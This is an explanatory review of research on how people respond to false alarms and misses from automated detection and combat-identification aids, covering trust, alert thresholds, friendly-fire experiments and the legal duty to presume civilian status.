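When both errors are easy to see, people may even judge misses more harshly than false alarms. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) ran three experiments with 33 people each. Participants saw sequences of ten images of people near railway tracks, each beside a copy in which a simulated AI had highlighted everyone it detected. They rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100.

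In the second experiment, the average rating was 95 when the AI made no errors, 79 when it highlighted an object as a person, and 65 when it missed someone. The ratings depended heavily on where the error occurred.

| Position of the missed person or falsely marked object | Rating after a miss | Rating after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| In the train's path, under 40 m away | 38 | – |
| In the train's path, 40–80 m away | 53 | – |
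| In the train's path, over 80 m away | 57 | – |
| Outside the path, under 40 m away | 69 | 78 |
| Outside the path, 40–80 m away | 78 | 79 |
| Outside the path, over 80 m away | 80 | 82 |

Outside the train's path, participants rated misses significantly lower than false alarms only at close range. They seem to have judged errors by how dangerous they were, although the instructions said that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it could not assess danger. Almost no false alarms occurred in the train's path, so part of the overall gap between 65 and 79 came from comparing errors in different places.

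In the third experiment, adding a false alarm to sequences in which the AI had already missed someone lowered people's rating of the AI by only about 6 points. A false alarm alone had lowered it by 16 points in the second experiment.

Müller's participants only gave ratings. They had no train to stop and no other work for an alert to interrupt, so the experiments do not show which error would have changed their behaviour more.

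### Trust in the aid, in a teammate and in oneself

A 2023 Canadian experiment measured trust in more than the aid. Fifty psychology students searched sonar images of the seabed for mines. They gave a first answer, saw advice from a recognition aid and from a supposed human teammate in the next room, and gave a final answer. The researchers scripted the advice from both. For one group, the aid gave false alarms on 25% of trials and missed mines on 5.6%. For the other group, these figures were reversed. The teammate made both errors equally often and was about as accurate as the aid.

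Trust in the aid fell during the session but did not differ significantly between the two groups. Self-confidence rose only among students with the miss-prone aid. They also trusted the teammate more, though that difference was barely significant and did not clearly grow over time. The researchers suggested that these students had credited themselves for finding mines that the aid missed, or had seen the teammate find them.

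Students received no feedback after practice, so some may have taken false alarms for real mines. They also knew the aid compared objects with a database of known mines, which may have made its false alarms seem excusable. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether false alarms lower trust when people recognise them.

Rising self-confidence could still make people depend less on a miss-prone aid, even if their trust in it stayed the same, because they may follow whichever they trust more, the aid or their own judgment. The researchers reported only the ratings and left the students' use of the advice to a separate publication.

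### Why stated trust and behaviour can disagree

Questionnaires usually measure trust in the aid as a whole, while a soldier has to decide whether to act on one alert or search one scene where the aid has given no alert. That decision also depends on the soldier's own ability, the time available and the consequences of being wrong. Soldiers may act on an alert they distrust because ignoring a real target would be disastrous, or check one they trust because checking takes two seconds.

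*A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, 2014) describes behaviour that depended little on the type of error. Sixty students followed a moving box with a mouse and could switch to a hidden window to see whether a cart was ready. Each group used one of four aids, which were equally good at telling full carts from others but had different thresholds. The aid with the loosest threshold caught 91% of full carts and gave false alarms on 15% of the others. The strictest caught 67% and gave false alarms on 3%.

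Students responded to about 97% of alarms, with no significant difference between the groups. The groups also switched windows without an alarm about equally often. The rewards explain much of this. Following the box earned three points a second, and a full cart earned 100. A two-second check would lose six points, so checking was worthwhile whenever more than about one alarm in 17 was true. Most alarms were true in every group, so students could have held quite different opinions of the four aids and still answered nearly every alarm. They also received no explicit notice of misses, so those with the strictest aid may not have realised how much it missed.

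People may also mean something different by trust than researchers expect. In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2010), 56 people did the chemical-plant task without checking, which Manzey and colleagues described in 2014, so the two publications may cover some of the same people. Participants answered more alarms when more of them were true, but trusted the alarms least when half were true, and more when only 10% were. They may have been rating how predictable the alarms were, since an alarm that is nearly always false is easy to interpret.

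The share of alarms that participants believed to be true predicted their responses (correlation 0.65) much better than their trust did (roughly 0.3). Once the researchers accounted for that belief, trust did not clearly help explain behaviour. However, they measured trust with a single scale, which may have missed the parts of trust that matter.

In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey and Handley (2016) used a more detailed measure with 88 participants, who did a flight task while responding to a signalling system. False alarms affected compliance but not reliance, and misses affected reliance but not compliance, as Meyer's account predicts. Trust ratings helped explain the effect of false alarms on compliance, but the evidence favoured the view that misses reduced reliance through something other than trust. Chancey and Handley concluded that compliance and reliance do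 not come from two types of trust.

A person can stop relying on an aid's silence without feeling distrust, because they have learned that it misses things and plan to look for themselves. Two separate behaviours therefore need not come from different feelings. Researchers have added to the confusion by using the word "trust" in different ways. Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2015) point out in *The Role of Trust as a Mediator Between System Characteristics and Response Behaviors* that some define trust as the behaviour itself, which by definition rules out any gap between trust and behaviour.

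### How much harm comes from interruption

In the experiment by Zuniga and colleagues, students with looser aids checked the cart more often after alarms because they had more alarms to answer. Whether such extra checking harms people's other work depends on how many alerts the aid gives and how it delivers them. In the experiments by Wickens and Colcombe, lowering the threshold raised the number of alerts from 46 to 58 for every 80 aircraft. Average tracking error still fell by about 11%, so the benefit of the lower threshold outweighed any harm from extra interruptions. But that increase in alerts is much smaller than the tenfold difference in the earlier example.

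Wickens and Colcombe also compared spoken alerts with a coloured border around the traffic display. At the higher threshold, the pilots tracked equally well with both. At the lower threshold, tracking error was about 5% higher with spoken alerts, though the difference was not significant at the 5% level. This is weak evidence that sound becomes disruptive as alerts become more frequent.

Quieter alerts also have a drawback. At the higher threshold, pilots told conflicts from safe passes much better with spoken alerts (d′ of 2.14) than with the border (1.37). At the lower threshold, the difference almost disappeared. Adding a "maybe" level for uncertain cases did not help, and in the first experiment it raised tracking error by about 7%. Designers should therefore test a new display with people who have other work to do.

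### Changing the threshold or the display

Interruption by alerts cannot explain all the harm, because students in the 2007 experiment whose aid was prone to false alarms tracked worse even before an alert had sounded. A difference in visibility between false alarms and misses cannot explain it all either, because false alarms reduced reliance even when Wiczorek and colleagues made both errors equally visible. Reluctance to miss a target could account for both results, but nobody has tested it separately from the other explanations in a realistic search for targets.

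A single loss of trust fits the evidence least well. In the tank search, false alarms and misses reduced trust by similar amounts but reduced performance by different amounts. Chancey and Handley also found that each type of error affected a different behaviour. Madhavan and colleagues found that obvious mistakes can lower trust in an aid's other advice, but false alarms are not the only errors that do this.

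Designers therefore have reason to try less disruptive alerts and better information about the aid's errors before they accept more misses. These changes are unlikely to remove all the harm, because people also respond to how often alerts are right, and changing the display alone cannot improve that.

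## Soldiers deciding whether to shoot

Better displays may help a soldier find marked objects and dismiss false marks sooner, but the soldier still has to decide whether to fire, and a mistake can be fatal. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (Kogler, 2003) reports that friendly fire killed 35 Americans and wounded 72 in the 1991 Gulf War.

### How identification differs from detection

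Bryant and Smith (2009), in *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, describe the decision as four steps. The soldier detects something of interest, classifies it (as a tank, for example), identifies it as friendly, hostile or neutral, and then chooses an action that the rules of engagement allow. Identification here means determining allegiance, not a vehicle's exact model.

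An aid can be good at detecting people without helping soldiers identify them. An aid built to find people works correctly when it marks a friendly soldier or a civilian, so a soldier who takes the mark as a warning of an enemy has misunderstood it. Shooting a friend because of that misunderstanding is irreversible, and so far more serious than losing a few seconds to check a false mark on a rock.

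Signal detection theory still applies, with enemies as the signal and friends or civilians as the noise. The soldier's threshold for treating a figure as hostile is usually called the criterion. An aid that supplies new information about which side a figure is on can improve sensitivity, the soldier's ability to tell enemies from friends and civilians. An aid that only shifts the criterion makes the soldier more or less willing to shoot friends and enemies alike.

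### What "unknown" means

A friend-or-foe device gives the soldier new information. The soldier points a laser on the rifle at a figure, and if the figure is a friendly soldier, a transponder on that soldier's helmet sends back a coded radio reply. The device then signals "friend". If it receives no valid reply, it signals "unknown". It has no signal for "enemy", because a civilian or a friend with a flat battery would also fail to reply. Kogler cites an estimate that the hardware was nearly 99% reliable, but warns that combat damage and allies without transponders could make the device much less reliable in use.

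Blue-force tracking gives soldiers the positions of friendly units, whereas a friend-or-foe device queries one particular target (Bryant and Smith, 2009, *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*). An empty spot on the tracking map is as ambiguous as an "unknown" result from a friend-or-foe device, because a friend whose position the system lacks may be there.

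The chance that an "unknown" is a friend depends on who is in the area. If f is the share of queried people who are friendly, and t is the share of those friends with a working transponder,

probability that an "unknown" is a friend = f(1 − t) / [f(1 − t) + (1 − f)]

| Friends with a working transponder | Chance that an "unknown" is a friend, if a third of people queried are friendly | The same chance, if nine-tenths are friendly |
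|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.5% | 8% |
| 90% | 5% | 47% |
| 60% | 17% | 78% |

When nine in ten friendly transponders work, an "unknown" result almost rules out a friend in an area with few friendly forces, but leaves close to an even chance of one where a large majority are friendly. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 received no friend-or-foe reply from it, but nearly all the aircraft flying in that war were friendly.

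A person who isn't a friendly soldier may be a civilian rather than an enemy. If a village contained 10 friendly soldiers, 2 enemies and 88 civilians, and every transponder worked, the device would signal "unknown" for 90 people, 88 of them civilians. It would protect the friendly soldiers but not the civilians.

When a device labels a friend "unknown", the error is a miss if the device is meant to detect friends, but a false alarm if the soldier treats "unknown" as a warning of an enemy.

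### Live fire with an imperfect device

Dzindolet and colleagues had called for tests more realistic than their slides of camouflaged soldiers. In late 2002, Kogler ran such a test with 12 military police soldiers at the Army's Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. The soldiers fired live ammunition at silhouettes that popped up 75 to 200 metres away for three or four seconds. In each run, ten silhouettes were in an enemy camouflage pattern and five were in the standard US Army one. A soldier could query a silhouette by pressing a switch on the rifle, and then heard "friend" or "unknown" through a headset.

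Each soldier completed nine runs with no device, a perfect device or a "60% reliable" one, wearing goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light. Before each run, Kogler told them how reliable the device would be. Their orders were to shoot every enemy on sight and to fire at as few friends and non-combatants as possible.

The 60% figure applied only to friendly silhouettes. The imperfect device recognised three of the five, and signalled "unknown" for the other two and for all ten enemies. If "unknown" counts as correct for an enemy, the device was right about 13 of the 15 silhouettes, or 87%.

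With no device, the soldiers fired at 83 of 180 friendly silhouettes. With the 60% device they fired at 38, and with the perfect device they fired at none.

| Light through the goggles | Friends fired at, no device | Friends fired at, 60% device | Friends fired at among those the 60% device called "unknown"* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 33% | 15% | 38% |
| 10% | 37% | 20% | 50% |
| 2% | 68% | 28% | 71% |
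| All runs | 46% | 21% | 53% |

*Calculated from Kogler's raw figures, assuming that soldiers never fired after hearing "friend".

The assumption behind the last column is plausible. Soldiers always held their fire when the perfect device said "friend". The 60% device failed to recognise two friends in each run, and nobody using it fired at more than two friends in a run.

The "unknown" signal seems to have added little danger for friends, although Kogler concluded that soldiers wearing the darkest goggles had depended too much on the 60% device and so fired at friends it labelled "unknown". The soldiers did report relying more on the device than on their eyes in those runs. But they fired at 71% of the friends it failed to recognise, compared with 68% of all friends when they wore the same goggles without the device. They were less likely to fire at the three friends the device recognised,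 and about as likely to fire at the other two as they were without it.

Firing somewhat more readily after "unknown" would have made sense, because the signal raised the chance that a silhouette was an enemy from 67% to 83%. Across all the goggles, soldiers fired at 53% of unrecognised friends, compared with 46% of friends when they had no device. With 12 soldiers, that difference could easily be due to chance. The small sample also limits the evidence that the device helped. The 60% device reduced fire at friends in all three lighting conditions, but the reduction was statistically significant only with the darkest goggles.

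The device did not appear to make soldiers miss more enemies. They failed to fire at about 13% of enemy silhouettes with no device, 12% with the 60% device and 9% with the perfect one. These differences were not statistically significant, but Kogler's figures are also consistent with soldiers missing up to about one more enemy in 20 with the 60% device than with no device.

The design made such a loss unlikely. The device never identified an enemy as a friend, so it never gave soldiers a reason to spare one, as it might have if the enemy had captured a transponder. It could still have slowed them down, since querying a silhouette took 1.9 seconds on average. But soldiers fired their first shot at an enemy after 3.3 seconds with a device and 3.4 without one. Kogler's explanation is that soldiers decided faster once they had the device's answer.

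Two-thirds of the silhouettes were enemies, and none were civilians. With the perfect device, "unknown" always meant an enemy, so a soldier could have fired on that signal without looking at the uniform. In the village described above, the same habit could lead a soldier to shoot civilians.

### A detector that favours one side

An aid that only detects people may still find one side more easily than the other, for example because one uniform stands out more from the background. Its marks then hint at which side a person is on. Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017), in *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, tested how soldiers respond to such a hint.

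Reiner and colleagues asked 28 soldiers to detect and identify simulated people in an immersive virtual environment, by day and by night, with and without a detector. Depending on the condition, the detector was more likely to mark hostile figures, more likely to mark friendly ones, or equally likely to mark either. It helped the soldiers find people, especially at night. The soldiers also told friends from enemies better when the figures were marked, perhaps because the marks gave them more time to look.

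The soldiers' criterion for marked figures changed with the detector's bias, but by less than it should have. Psychologists call this pattern "sluggish beta". Beta (β) expresses the criterion as a ratio. To keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, a soldier should treat a figure as hostile when what they see is at least β times as likely to come from an enemy as from a friend, where

β = (probability of a friend / probability of an enemy) × (cost of shooting a friend / cost of sparing an enemy)

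A person with sluggish beta adjusts it in the right direction but leaves it too close to 1.

Suppose a detector marks three enemies for every friend, and a soldier's d′ for telling them apart is 1.5. If both mistakes are equally bad, β should be 1/3. The soldier should then set their criterion ln 3 / 1.5, or about 0.73 standard deviations, below the midpoint between the means of the two distributions.

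| Soldier's adjustment | Marked friends shot | Marked enemies spared | Wrong decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| Half of the ideal | 35% | 13% | 19% |
| Ideal for equal costs | 49% | 7% | 18% |

Adjusting halfway gives the soldier most of the possible gain in accuracy. Adjusting fully means shooting about half of the marked friends, and this adds few mistakes overall only because few marked figures are friends. If shooting a friend is three times as bad as sparing an enemy, the best β is 1 and the soldier should not adjust.

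Adjusting too little may protect friends or endanger them, depending on which side the detector favours. If it marks three friends for every enemy, the figures for friends and enemies are reversed, and a soldier who adjusts only halfway shoots 13% of marked friends instead of 7%. Reiner and colleagues similarly advised judging the effects of a biased detector in the context of the operation.

People also adjust their criteria for shooting to how predictable each side looks. Bryant and Smith asked participants to play an infantry soldier in a computer simulation and shoot only enemies. Friends and enemies differed in uniform, equipment and behaviour, but in some blocks one of these cues became unreliable for one side. Participants still told the sides apart equally well. They became slightly readier to shoot when the unreliable cue was the enemies', and much more hesitant when it was the friends'.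 That would make sense if they considered shooting a friend worse than failing to shoot an enemy.

### Marks on civilians and wrong labels

*Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* reports data from 40 active-duty soldiers who judged approaching figures by their camouflage. The soldiers leaned towards shooting, calling 58% of the figures enemies when only half were. They misjudged 31% of friends and 15% of enemies. They leaned this way when the researchers had blended the two camouflage patterns. With the clearest patterns, they made slightly more mistakes about enemies than about friends.

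Marking the figure with a yellow box or a soft glow made no clear difference to these mistakes. The marks didn't show which side the figure was on, unlike the graded threat displays that Gardony and colleagues tested later, so they could help only by drawing attention to the figure sooner. They didn't do that, probably because the figure always came from one of four places and was easy to find. Soldiers let a boxed figure come slightly closer before deciding, to 25 metres on average, compared with about 28 for an unmarked one.

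The aid also marked three or four of the civilians in view at any moment, so only about one visible mark in four or five was on the approaching figure. Soldiers did no worse under these conditions, but this is weak evidence that false marks are harmless. The researchers had told them to ignore marked civilians and judge only the figure in camouflage. The trigger buttons recorded only decisions about that figure, so the experiment could not show whether a mark would lead someone to shoot a civilian. The researchers also did not test a version in which the aid marked no civilians, so they could not measure the effect of the false marks.

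The Army has also tested labels that name a vehicle, giving 20 soldiers labels that were correct 100%, 75% or 50% of the time. *Simulating human vehicle identification performance with infrared imagery and augmented reality assistance* (Graybeal, Nguyen and Du Bosq, 2019) covers the same task. Graybeal and Du Bosq also worked on the tank search by Monfort and colleagues.

An accuracy of 50% should be judged differently for a label than for a detector. If half the scenes contain a target, a detector that is right half the time about whether one is present is worthless, because guessing would do as well. But if a vehicle could be any of ten equally common types, a guess would be right only one time in ten, so a label that is right half the time is much better than guessing.

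A soldier still can't decide whether to shoot from the percentage alone. Suppose five of the ten types are friendly and five hostile, and the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine types. A vehicle labeled hostile would then be friendly 28% of the time. If the aid mistook vehicles only for others on the same side, that figure would be zero, although half of its labels would still be wrong. To judge the risk of friendly fire, evaluators need to count the labels that put a vehicle on the wrong side.

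### Which errors the soldiers met

None of these experiments with soldiers compared a false-alarm-prone aid with a miss-prone one. Kogler varied how many friends the device recognised, and all the device's errors were of one kind. The vehicle-label study varied only overall accuracy. Reiner and colleagues varied which side the detector tended to overlook, so they compared two patterns of misses. In the virtual-reality experiment, the aid was equally likely to mark a civilian falsely in every condition that included it.

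Monfort and colleagues compared false alarms and misses in a tank search, but their participants were students and online workers, who had no friendly vehicles to avoid. It remains possible that false alarms harm a soldier's search more than misses do, and that misses or wrong labels do more harm once the soldier is deciding whether to fire.

### Telling soldiers how the aid errs

If soldiers adjust too little, one remedy is to tell them how often the aid is right, but the wrong figure can mislead them. Kogler's soldiers were told that their device was "60% reliable". A soldier who took this to mean that 40% of "unknown" signals came from friends would have been far too cautious, because only 17% did.

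In a 2009 study by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, participants told friends from enemies with the help of a simulated device whose "friend" signals were always right. Half of the participants learned the predictive value of the device's "unknown" signal, meaning how often a person it marked "unknown" was an enemy. Du, Huang and Yang (2019) report in *Not all information is equal* that this information had a positive effect on trust and reliance.

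In a follow-up published in 2011, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson tested four ways of displaying predictive values, using either a pie chart or a random mesh pattern that was either integrated with other information or kept separate. According to Du and colleagues, participants relied on the device more appropriately, and told friends from enemies better, with the integrated display and the mesh.

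In Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, Hollands explained that participants who knew about a detector's bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. That should counteract sluggish beta, but it may not reduce friendly fire. In the example with a detector that favours enemies, going from half to full adjustment would raise the share of marked friends shot from 35% to 49%. Soldiers who learn about such a bias also need to know how seriously their commanders regard shooting a friend compared with failing to shoot an enemy.

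Du and colleagues compared three ways of describing a detection aid to 60 university students. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair, and could switch to another screen to look for a person in four drone images. They could see only one screen at a time. The aid sounded an alert when it registered a person, and a person appeared in 30% of trials. Each student did 50 trials with a poorer version of the aid (d′ of 1.5) and 50 with a better one (d′ of 3).

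One group learned the detector's overall accuracy, another its predictive values, and the last its hit rate and correct-rejection rate (the share of empty scenes on which it gives no alert). These figures stayed on the screen throughout. In the table, reliance means neither checking the images nor reporting a person when there was no alert, and compliance means reporting a person after an alert without checking the images.

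| | Told overall accuracy | Told predictive values | Told hit and correct-rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures for the poorer detector | 74% | Alerts 54%, silences 92% | Hits 87%, correct rejections 69% |
| Reliance, poorer detector | 47% | 84% | 38% |
| Compliance, poorer detector | 32% | 18% | 33% |
| Total score, poorer detector | 10.6 | 11.0 | 9.9 |
| Figures for the better detector | 90% | Alerts 78%, silences 97% | Hits 93%, correct rejections 89% |
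| Reliance, better detector | 80% | 91% | 60% |
| Compliance, better detector | 58% | 48% | 55% |
| Total score, better detector | 12.2 | 12.2 | 11.4 |

Students who knew the predictive values relied most on the detector's silence. Those who knew the hit and correct-rejection rates tracked the circle worst and had significantly lower total scores than the other two groups. The groups did not differ significantly in compliance, accuracy in detecting people, or trust in the detector. So the benefit came mainly from leaving the tracking task less often while the detector was silent.

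The students could not easily turn hit rates into predictive values, because they had to estimate the base rate themselves. Hit rates are also easy to misread, since someone told that an aid catches 87% of threats may think that 87% of its alerts are right. For the poorer detector, the real figure was 54%.

Du and colleagues judged the students' reliance against a doubtful standard. If 92% of silences were right, they thought students should accept about 92% of them and check the rest. This is probability matching again, which is a poor strategy unless students can tell which silences are suspicious.

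When the poorer detector stayed silent, checking whether it was right could gain a student at most about 0.4 points on average, and it took the student away from a tracking task worth up to ten points. Students were therefore probably best off accepting every silence. Those who knew the predictive values came closest to doing this, so Du and colleagues' main conclusion still holds.

The study's claim that students checked alerts too often is less secure. A student who reported a false alarm lost five points, and 46% of the poorer detector's alerts were false, so checking many of them may have been worthwhile. The group that knew the predictive values checked more of these alerts than the other groups, but the difference was not statistically significant. If that difference is real, telling people the predictive values made them trust the detector's silence more and its alerts less, as expected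 under Meyer's account.

The experiment did not compare types of error. Both detectors made more false alarms than misses. The poorer one made 11 false alarms and 2 misses, and the better one made 4 false alarms and 1 miss. Predictive values might affect people differently if most of the errors were misses, because people told these values would then have more reason to check for themselves when the detector gave no alarm.

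### When disclosure adds little

Telling people how reliable an automated aid is does not always help them use it well. Du and colleagues review a 2016 experiment in which participants supervised four drones that labelled targets as friend or enemy. Those who knew the overall accuracy of the labels used them more appropriately and performed better. But in a 2017 experiment with simulated sonar, rings showing how likely a target was did not seem to help people tell targets from noise. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), feedback designed to correct people's trust did not make their use of automated advice more accurate.

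People may also learn much of what they need from experience. The students in Du and colleagues' study found out after every trial whether they had been right. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) found that people doing tracking and detection tasks used such feedback to adjust separately to the detector's alerts and silences. Those who were also told about the detector's accuracy adjusted only slightly faster.

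Soldiers get much less feedback than students who can correct themselves within a few trials. They may never learn that a figure they let pass was an enemy, and by the time they learn that they have shot a friend, it is too late. Disclosure could therefore matter more to soldiers, and the results from students may understate its value. That is a reason to test it with soldiers who receive no feedback.

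An aid's predictive values are the most useful figures for soldiers but also the hardest to supply. Engineers can measure the aid's hit rate on a test range, but its predictive values change with the people and vehicles around the soldier. A soldier who learned in training that 5% of "unknown" signals come from friends would be much too ready to shoot in an area where 47% do. Commanders may do better to tell soldiers which friendly units nearby lack transponders and whether civilians are present, and to update this as people move.

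## Where to set the threshold when an alert can lead to a killing

How much evidence an aid should need before giving an alert depends on how often its alerts are right and how serious each kind of error is. The standard rule for combining the two is a fuller version of the formula for β, the soldier's criterion for shooting. The rule works well for an aid that acts alone, but it can set a badly wrong threshold when a person accepts or rejects the aid's alerts.

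### The textbook rule

Suppose the aid has examined a scene and must either alert or stay silent. If there is a target, an alert earns the value of a hit and silence incurs the cost of a miss. If there is none, an alert incurs the cost of a false alarm and silence earns the value of a correct rejection. On average, alerting is the better choice when

P(target) × (cost of a miss + value of a hit) > P(no target) × (cost of a false alarm + value of a correct rejection)

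where both probabilities already take account of the evidence in the scene.

The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier that evidence is with a target present than without one. Multiplying it by the odds of a target before looking gives the odds afterwards, so the aid should alert when

likelihood ratio > (non-target odds) × (cost of a false alarm + value of a correct rejection) / (cost of a miss + value of a hit)

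The non-target odds are the number of empty scenes for every scene with a target, which is 49 in the earlier example. At the loose threshold, the weakest evidence that triggers an alert has a likelihood ratio of about 0.36, meaning it is nearly three times as likely to appear in an empty scene as in one with a target. At the strict threshold, the ratio is about 15. Dividing the odds by these ratios shows that, for the aid alone, the loose threshold is best if the stakes in a scene with a target are about 136 times those in an empty scene, and the strict threshold is best if they are about 3.3 times. If the stakes are equal, the aid should alert only when the likelihood ratio is at least 49. It would then find only 38 of the 100 targets and give about 12 false alarms.

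Nobody can measure these stakes the way engineers measure a hit rate. Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, applied the rule to a system that labels aircraft as friendly or hostile, and described the values assigned to the possible outcomes as "subjective judgments" by command authorities. The required likelihood ratio depends only on those values and on the mix of friendly and hostile aircraft. Better sensors do not change the required ratio, but they more often produce evidence strong enough to meet it.

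Ralston illustrated this with invented figures. Nine aircraft in ten were friendly, and wrongly labelling an aircraft "hostile" was nine times as serious as labelling a real enemy one step short of "hostile". The required likelihood ratio was therefore 9 × 9, or 81. His four sources of information could meet this requirement, since their most incriminating combination of readings had a ratio of 270. If 99 aircraft in 100 were friendly, the requirement would rise to 891 and no combination would meet it, so the least harmful policy would be never to engage.

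Adding sources helped more than moving the threshold could. When Ralston set the system to label half of the enemy aircraft "hostile", it also mislabeled about 1% of friendly aircraft with four sources and 0.2% with seven. That gain depended on the new sources making their mistakes independently of the old ones.

### When the best setting for the aid is wrong for the pair

Engineers usually choose the threshold that gives the aid the best balance of hits and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, showed mathematically that this setting will not give the best results for the aid and its user together. They modeled the two as detectors with partly overlapping evidence, where the person checks when the aid alerts. The pair's performance depended heavily on how the aid's threshold interacted with how the person monitored. They concluded that designers could gain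 a great deal by considering the user's workload when choosing the threshold.

The 5,000-scene example shows how this can happen. The behaviour in the table is invented, and the table assumes that users report a target in an empty scene only if the aid has marked one there.

| | Loose aid, less careful users | Strict aid | Loose aid, more careful users |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts accepted | 60% of 95 | 95% of 57 | 90% of 95 |
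| False alarms accepted | 5% of 980 | 20% of 49 | 1% of 980 |
| Missed targets that users find themselves | 10% of 5 | 20% of 43 | 10% of 5 |
| Targets found in total | 58 | 63 | 86 |
| False alarms wrongly accepted | 49 | 10 | 10 |

The loose aid marks more targets than the strict aid, but less careful users find fewer targets with it and make about five times as many wrong acceptances. For them, the strict aid is better however one weighs missed targets against wrong acceptances. More careful users find 23 more targets with the loose aid and make the same number of wrong acceptances, though they have to check ten times as many alerts.

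The relative seriousness of the two errors determines where to set the threshold only when users' behaviour falls somewhere in between. If users of the loose aid accepted 75% of true alerts and 3% of false ones, they would find nine more targets than users of the strict aid and wrongly accept about 20 more false alarms. A commander would then have to decide whether finding one more target is worth about two more wrong acceptances.

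It is possible to build the user into the rule. Let *a* be the share of true alerts that users accept, *b* the share of false alarms they accept, and *s* the share of unmarked targets they find themselves. An alert on a real target raises the chance of finding it from *s* to *a*. An alert on an empty scene creates a chance *b* of acting wrongly. Ignoring the time spent checking, the aid should alert when

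likelihood ratio > (non-target odds) × (*b* × cost of a wrong action) / ((*a* − *s*) × cost of losing a target)

If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the best threshold for the strict aid's users is a likelihood ratio of about 13, close to the strict setting's 15. For the more careful users of the loose aid, it is about 0.6, close to the loose setting's 0.36. Each setting therefore looks roughly right for the people who use it, although one combination of setting and users does much better than the other. An engineer who studied only the strict aid's users would see little reason to change its setting.

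The formula is reliable only if *a*, *b* and *s* stay the same when the threshold moves, and the experiments on false alarms and misses suggest that they do not. Engineers therefore need to test several settings, each with users who have had time to get used to it, rather than assume that people will respond ideally. According to *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), earlier research suggests that people adjust sluggishly to an aid's verdicts.

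### Cues, labels and strike recommendations

The harm a false alarm can do depends on how the aid's output is used. A search cue directs the soldier's eyes to part of the scene. A false cue wastes a few seconds and perhaps some attention that a real target needed. An identity label assigns an object to a side, and a false "hostile" label can get a friend or a civilian killed, though the soldier may still be able to look again. A strike recommendation proposes an attack, often on a building or person that the reviewer knows only through intelligence records. A false recommendation can lead to many deaths, and the reviewer may have nothing to check it against except the records that produced it.

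Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* shows how a cut-off that might be acceptable for choosing whom to watch can become part of a case for killing someone. Its scenario is fictional but based on technology that the group says advanced militaries use. Software first flags unusual activity at a disused community centre, which is only a cue. A man's phone then enters the area, and a program gives him a risk score of seven out of ten, the cut-off for labelling someone a member of the opposing army. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips some of it and confirms the label. A drone's software later identifies men loading crates onto trucks, and the analyst urgently recommends a strike.

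The next table applies the textbook rule to the detector in the 5,000-scene example. The costs are invented, and the value of correct decisions is set to zero.

| Cost of a false alarm, compared with a miss | Likelihood ratio required | Targets marked | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hundredth | 0.49 | 94 | 820 |
| Equal | 49 | 38 | 12 |
| Three times | 147 | 23 | 3 |

The first row might suit a search cue, and the other two might suit an output that leads directly to an attack. A single threshold cannot suit both uses, so an aid that both cues and labels needs two.

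However, a false label does not always lead to an attack. If soldiers act on one false label in a hundred, and each wrongful attack is as bad as a miss, a false label does on average one-hundredth as much harm as a miss, and the loose setting in the first row is about right. If they act on one in five, the required likelihood ratio rises to about 10. A developer who justifies a loose setting by pointing to human review is therefore assuming that reviewers reject a certain share of false labels, and should have to show that they do.

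### Protecting soldiers and protecting civilians

The argument that a soldier can dismiss a false mark but may not survive missing an enemy is strongest where the enemy can fire first. It also applies to air defence, where one missile that gets through can kill everyone the battery was protecting.

In one of Ralston's examples with a more severe threat, half of the aircraft were hostile, and labelling an enemy "friend" carried the same penalty as labelling a friend "hostile". The policy that minimised penalties then gave far more "hostile" labels. By his formula, this increase came from the larger share of enemies, which lowers the required ratio from 81 to 9 if the other penalties stay the same. The greater penalty for trusting an enemy made the system less likely to label aircraft "friend". Fear of missing an enemy may therefore justify withholding a "friend" label without justifying shooting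 sooner.

Those who put civilian protection first would demand much stronger evidence. Civilians usually far outnumber fighters in a town, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false "hostile" labels than true ones. Civilians also suffer the harm from these errors without having any say in the figures. If a commander counted only friendly losses, a wrongful attack on a civilian would count as little more than wasted ammunition, and almost anyone would be labelled hostile under the rule. The mathematics doesn't prevent this, so the commander has to decide, within the law, whose losses count.

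There is little public evidence that AI targeting makes strikes more precise and so spares civilians, as its supporters often argue it will. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined early US use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm, which rose after the US began using it. The rise does not show that AI caused the harm, since the number and type of strikes can change at the same time.

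The two aims can be partly reconciled, because an aid can have a loose threshold for marking something "look here" and a strict one for labelling it "hostile". A loose threshold also protects civilians better when the software is used to detect them. If it wrongly indicates that children may be in a building, the reviewer loses time, but if it misses children who are there, they may be killed.

### The duties to verify and to presume civilian status

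International law limits how far a commander can trade civilian lives against other losses. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that its objectives are neither civilians nor civilian objects. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that an objective is civilian. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for places normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as schools.

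The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. However, a 2023 revision of the Defense Department's Law of War Manual requires US commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

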